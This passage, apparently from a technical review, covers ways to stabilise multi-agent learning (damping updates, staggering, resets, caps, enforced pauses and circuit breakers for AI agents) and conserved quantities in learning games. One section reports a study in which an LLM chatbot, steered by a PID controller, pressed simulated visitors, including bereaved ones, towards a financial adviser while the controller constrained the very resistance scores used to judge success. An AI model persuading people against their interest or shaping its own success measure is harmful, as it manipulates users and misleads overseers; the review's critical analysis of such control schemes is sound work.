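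Smaller learning updates reduce overshooting, but scaling updates down can end an oscillation that capping them only limits. Suppose an agent that is $x$ away from equilibrium changes its position by $-2.2x$, so each error is 1.2 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. If an operator halves every update, the multiplier changes from $-1.2$ to $-0.1$, and the error soon disappears. If the operator instead caps each update at one unit, large errors stop growing, but the agent ends up jumping back and forth by one unit forever. Smaller updates also make agents slower to adapt when conditions change.

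*Staggering*, in which agents update at different times, helps when they all overreact together. On the two unequal roads, suppose half the drivers update on odd days and half on even days. Near equilibrium, each day's correction is half as large as before, and a small excess $d$ becomes

$$\Big(1 - \tfrac12\, a\,b(1-b)\Big)\,d .$$

With $b = 0.7$, the equilibrium is now stable up to $a \approx 19$ instead of 9.5. At $a = 16$, where traffic was chaotic, an excess shrinks to 68 per cent of its size each day. But staggering slows correction where traffic was already stable. At $a = 5$, drivers who all update together remove about 95 per cent of an excess in one day, while staggered drivers remove only about half. Staggering can also do harm when agents need to change together, for instance if half of them adopt a new message format that the other half can't read.

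Returning agents to an earlier strategy can undo harmful learning, but they may learn it again if the learning rule and conditions stay the same. Resetting agents can also fail if the operator controls only some of them. In the stag hunt, if the operator resets only one of two hare hunters to hunting stag, that agent soon learns to hunt hare again because its partner has not had time to adapt.

A cap on the number of agents limits the total coupling, and on the two roads it also keeps $a$ down. But small groups, like the five voters who make random mistakes, are more vulnerable to chance. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of instability is likely before deciding on a cap. Early-warning signals may help the operator time any of these measures, but they don't show which one to use.

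### Proposals for AI agents

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such measures for AI agents in safety-critical areas, including enforced pauses and a return to previous strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, they also suggest controlling whether models update at the same time, and limiting the size and frequency of learning updates and the number of agents that interact. Prices could limit the number of agents, much as some cities limit traffic by charging drivers to enter the centre.

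They are particularly concerned about synchronisation, since huge numbers of apparently different agents may run on a handful of models and react to the same signal in the same way. They also argue that existing documentation is inadequate for systems that continue to learn, because it describes a single model frozen before deployment. They want records of how deployed systems depend on one another and how their objectives and behaviour change.

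They cite the 2010 halt as a precedent for enforced pauses but do not report testing these measures on AI agents. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, asks for this kind of work in its 2026 call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The topics include "circuit breakers, (de)synchronisation, and limits on agent action rates", and models of how volatility depends on a group's size and structure. The call describes the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first major bottleneck.

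The call focuses on agents that belong to different owners, so its methods have to work even when nobody can observe or control the whole system. An exchange can halt all trading in a contract that trades only there, but an agent that one platform blocks may continue on another, as the share orders did in 2010. Schmidt Sciences therefore also invites research on agents that themselves help to stabilise a group, for cases where central control is undesirable or infeasible.

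### An attempt to steer a conversation

One experiment used a controller to steer conversations continuously instead of interrupting them. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) simulated a website that sells retirement planning. One language model played a chatbot that tried to persuade visitors to contact a financial adviser. Another played the visitor, with one of six personas, and scored its own resistance each turn.

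A learning program chose among four styles of persuasion. A *PID controller*, the kind of device that keeps a car at a steady speed, compared the visitor's resistance with a target and responded to the current gap, the accumulated gap and the latest change in the gap. The researchers ran 60,425 simulations. With the full system, 78.1 per cent of visitors chose to contact an adviser and ended with low resistance, compared with 46.1 per cent for a chatbot that had only a prompt.

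The gains came mainly from two sceptical personas, whose contact rates rose from about 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Three other personas already had rates above 90 per cent without the controller. For bereaved visitors, the rate fell from 90.1 to 65.6 per cent. Liss and colleagues attribute this fall to the system using persuasion where empathy would have been enough.

A more basic problem is that the controller works by restricting which resistance scores the visitor model can report. According to the paper's formulas, a visitor whose resistance is falling cannot report a rise, and vice versa. These limits reinforce whatever trend has begun, whereas a thermostat opposes changes in temperature. Since success requires a low final score, the controller also affects the measurement used to judge it. On a broader measure based on which action the visitor chose, the gap was smaller, at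 80.3 against 59.5 per cent.

Liss and colleagues conclude that the controller determines which attractor a conversation reaches, regardless of where it starts. In their analysis, the choice of learning program accounted for 97 per cent of the variation between the factors they compared, and assumptions about how resistance changes accounted for the rest. But the starting point clearly matters, because contact rates without the controller ranged from 0.6 to over 90 per cent depending on the visitor's persona, which the analysis did not include as a factor.

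They emphasise that every visitor was a language model and that real people do not report a resistance score each turn. The company chose the target, and some visitors might have been better off doing their own research, so a controller could reach the target every time and still produce unacceptable conversations.

### Building in conserved quantities

Designers who control the learning rule or the game may be able to make behaviour more regular from the start. In matching pennies, the conserved quantity $H$ keeps each trajectory on a single loop. In larger systems, each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension the state can move in. If a system has four variables and two such quantities, its trajectory stays on a two-dimensional surface, where smooth motion in continuous time cannot be chaotic.

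*From Chaos to Order* (Nagarajan, Balduzzi and Piliouras, 2020) develops ways to design network games with predictable learning dynamics, including games that combine teamwork and competition. It also gives conditions under which the dynamics have several independent conservation laws, which in some cases make chaos impossible.

As Chotibut and colleagues note, such laws no longer hold when learning takes discrete steps, but sometimes a change in the order of updates restores one. In the gradient example from the section on cycling, two agents that updated simultaneously with $\eta = 0.1$ spiralled outwards. Suppose they take turns instead, so that the second agent responds to the first one's new value:

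$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_{t+1}.$$

Substitution shows that $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ never changes. The agents therefore stay on an ellipse and never settle, but however long they run, their greatest distance from equilibrium is only about 5 per cent more than their smallest.

*Constants of Motion* (Piliouras and Wang, 2021) gives a similar law for agents that share interests and take turns. If both agents try to increase $xy$ with the same step size $\eta$, the conserved quantity is $x^2 - y^2 + \eta xy$. Both $x$ and $y$ can grow forever while it stays constant, so a conserved quantity does not by itself keep a system within bounds.

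A system with a conserved quantity can still be chaotic, as in the rock-paper-scissors game studied by Sato and colleagues. Piliouras and Wang's description of such quantities as an antidote to chaos is therefore too strong for a single one. They use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, in which pairs of trajectories keep coming together and separating. Two such trajectories must have the same value of the conserved quantity, so any set of starting points in which every pair behaves this way has zero volume. But each value could have its own chaotic set, and together these sets could fill the space.

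Their other main result is that gradient descent and multiplicative weights with small steps have as many independent conserved quantities as variables, at least on an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every state. The proof does not give formulas for these quantities. An operator who had a formula for one and could see every agent's strategy could monitor the quantity for drift, because any drift would mean that an agent had departed from its learning rule or that noise had entered the system.

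So far this work consists mainly of theorems and small examples, such as the three-player matching pennies in *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025). In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still listed extending it to larger systems and more agents as future research. Neural networks that learn from noisy rewards would be a hard test, because random errors would change the conserved quantity at almost every update.
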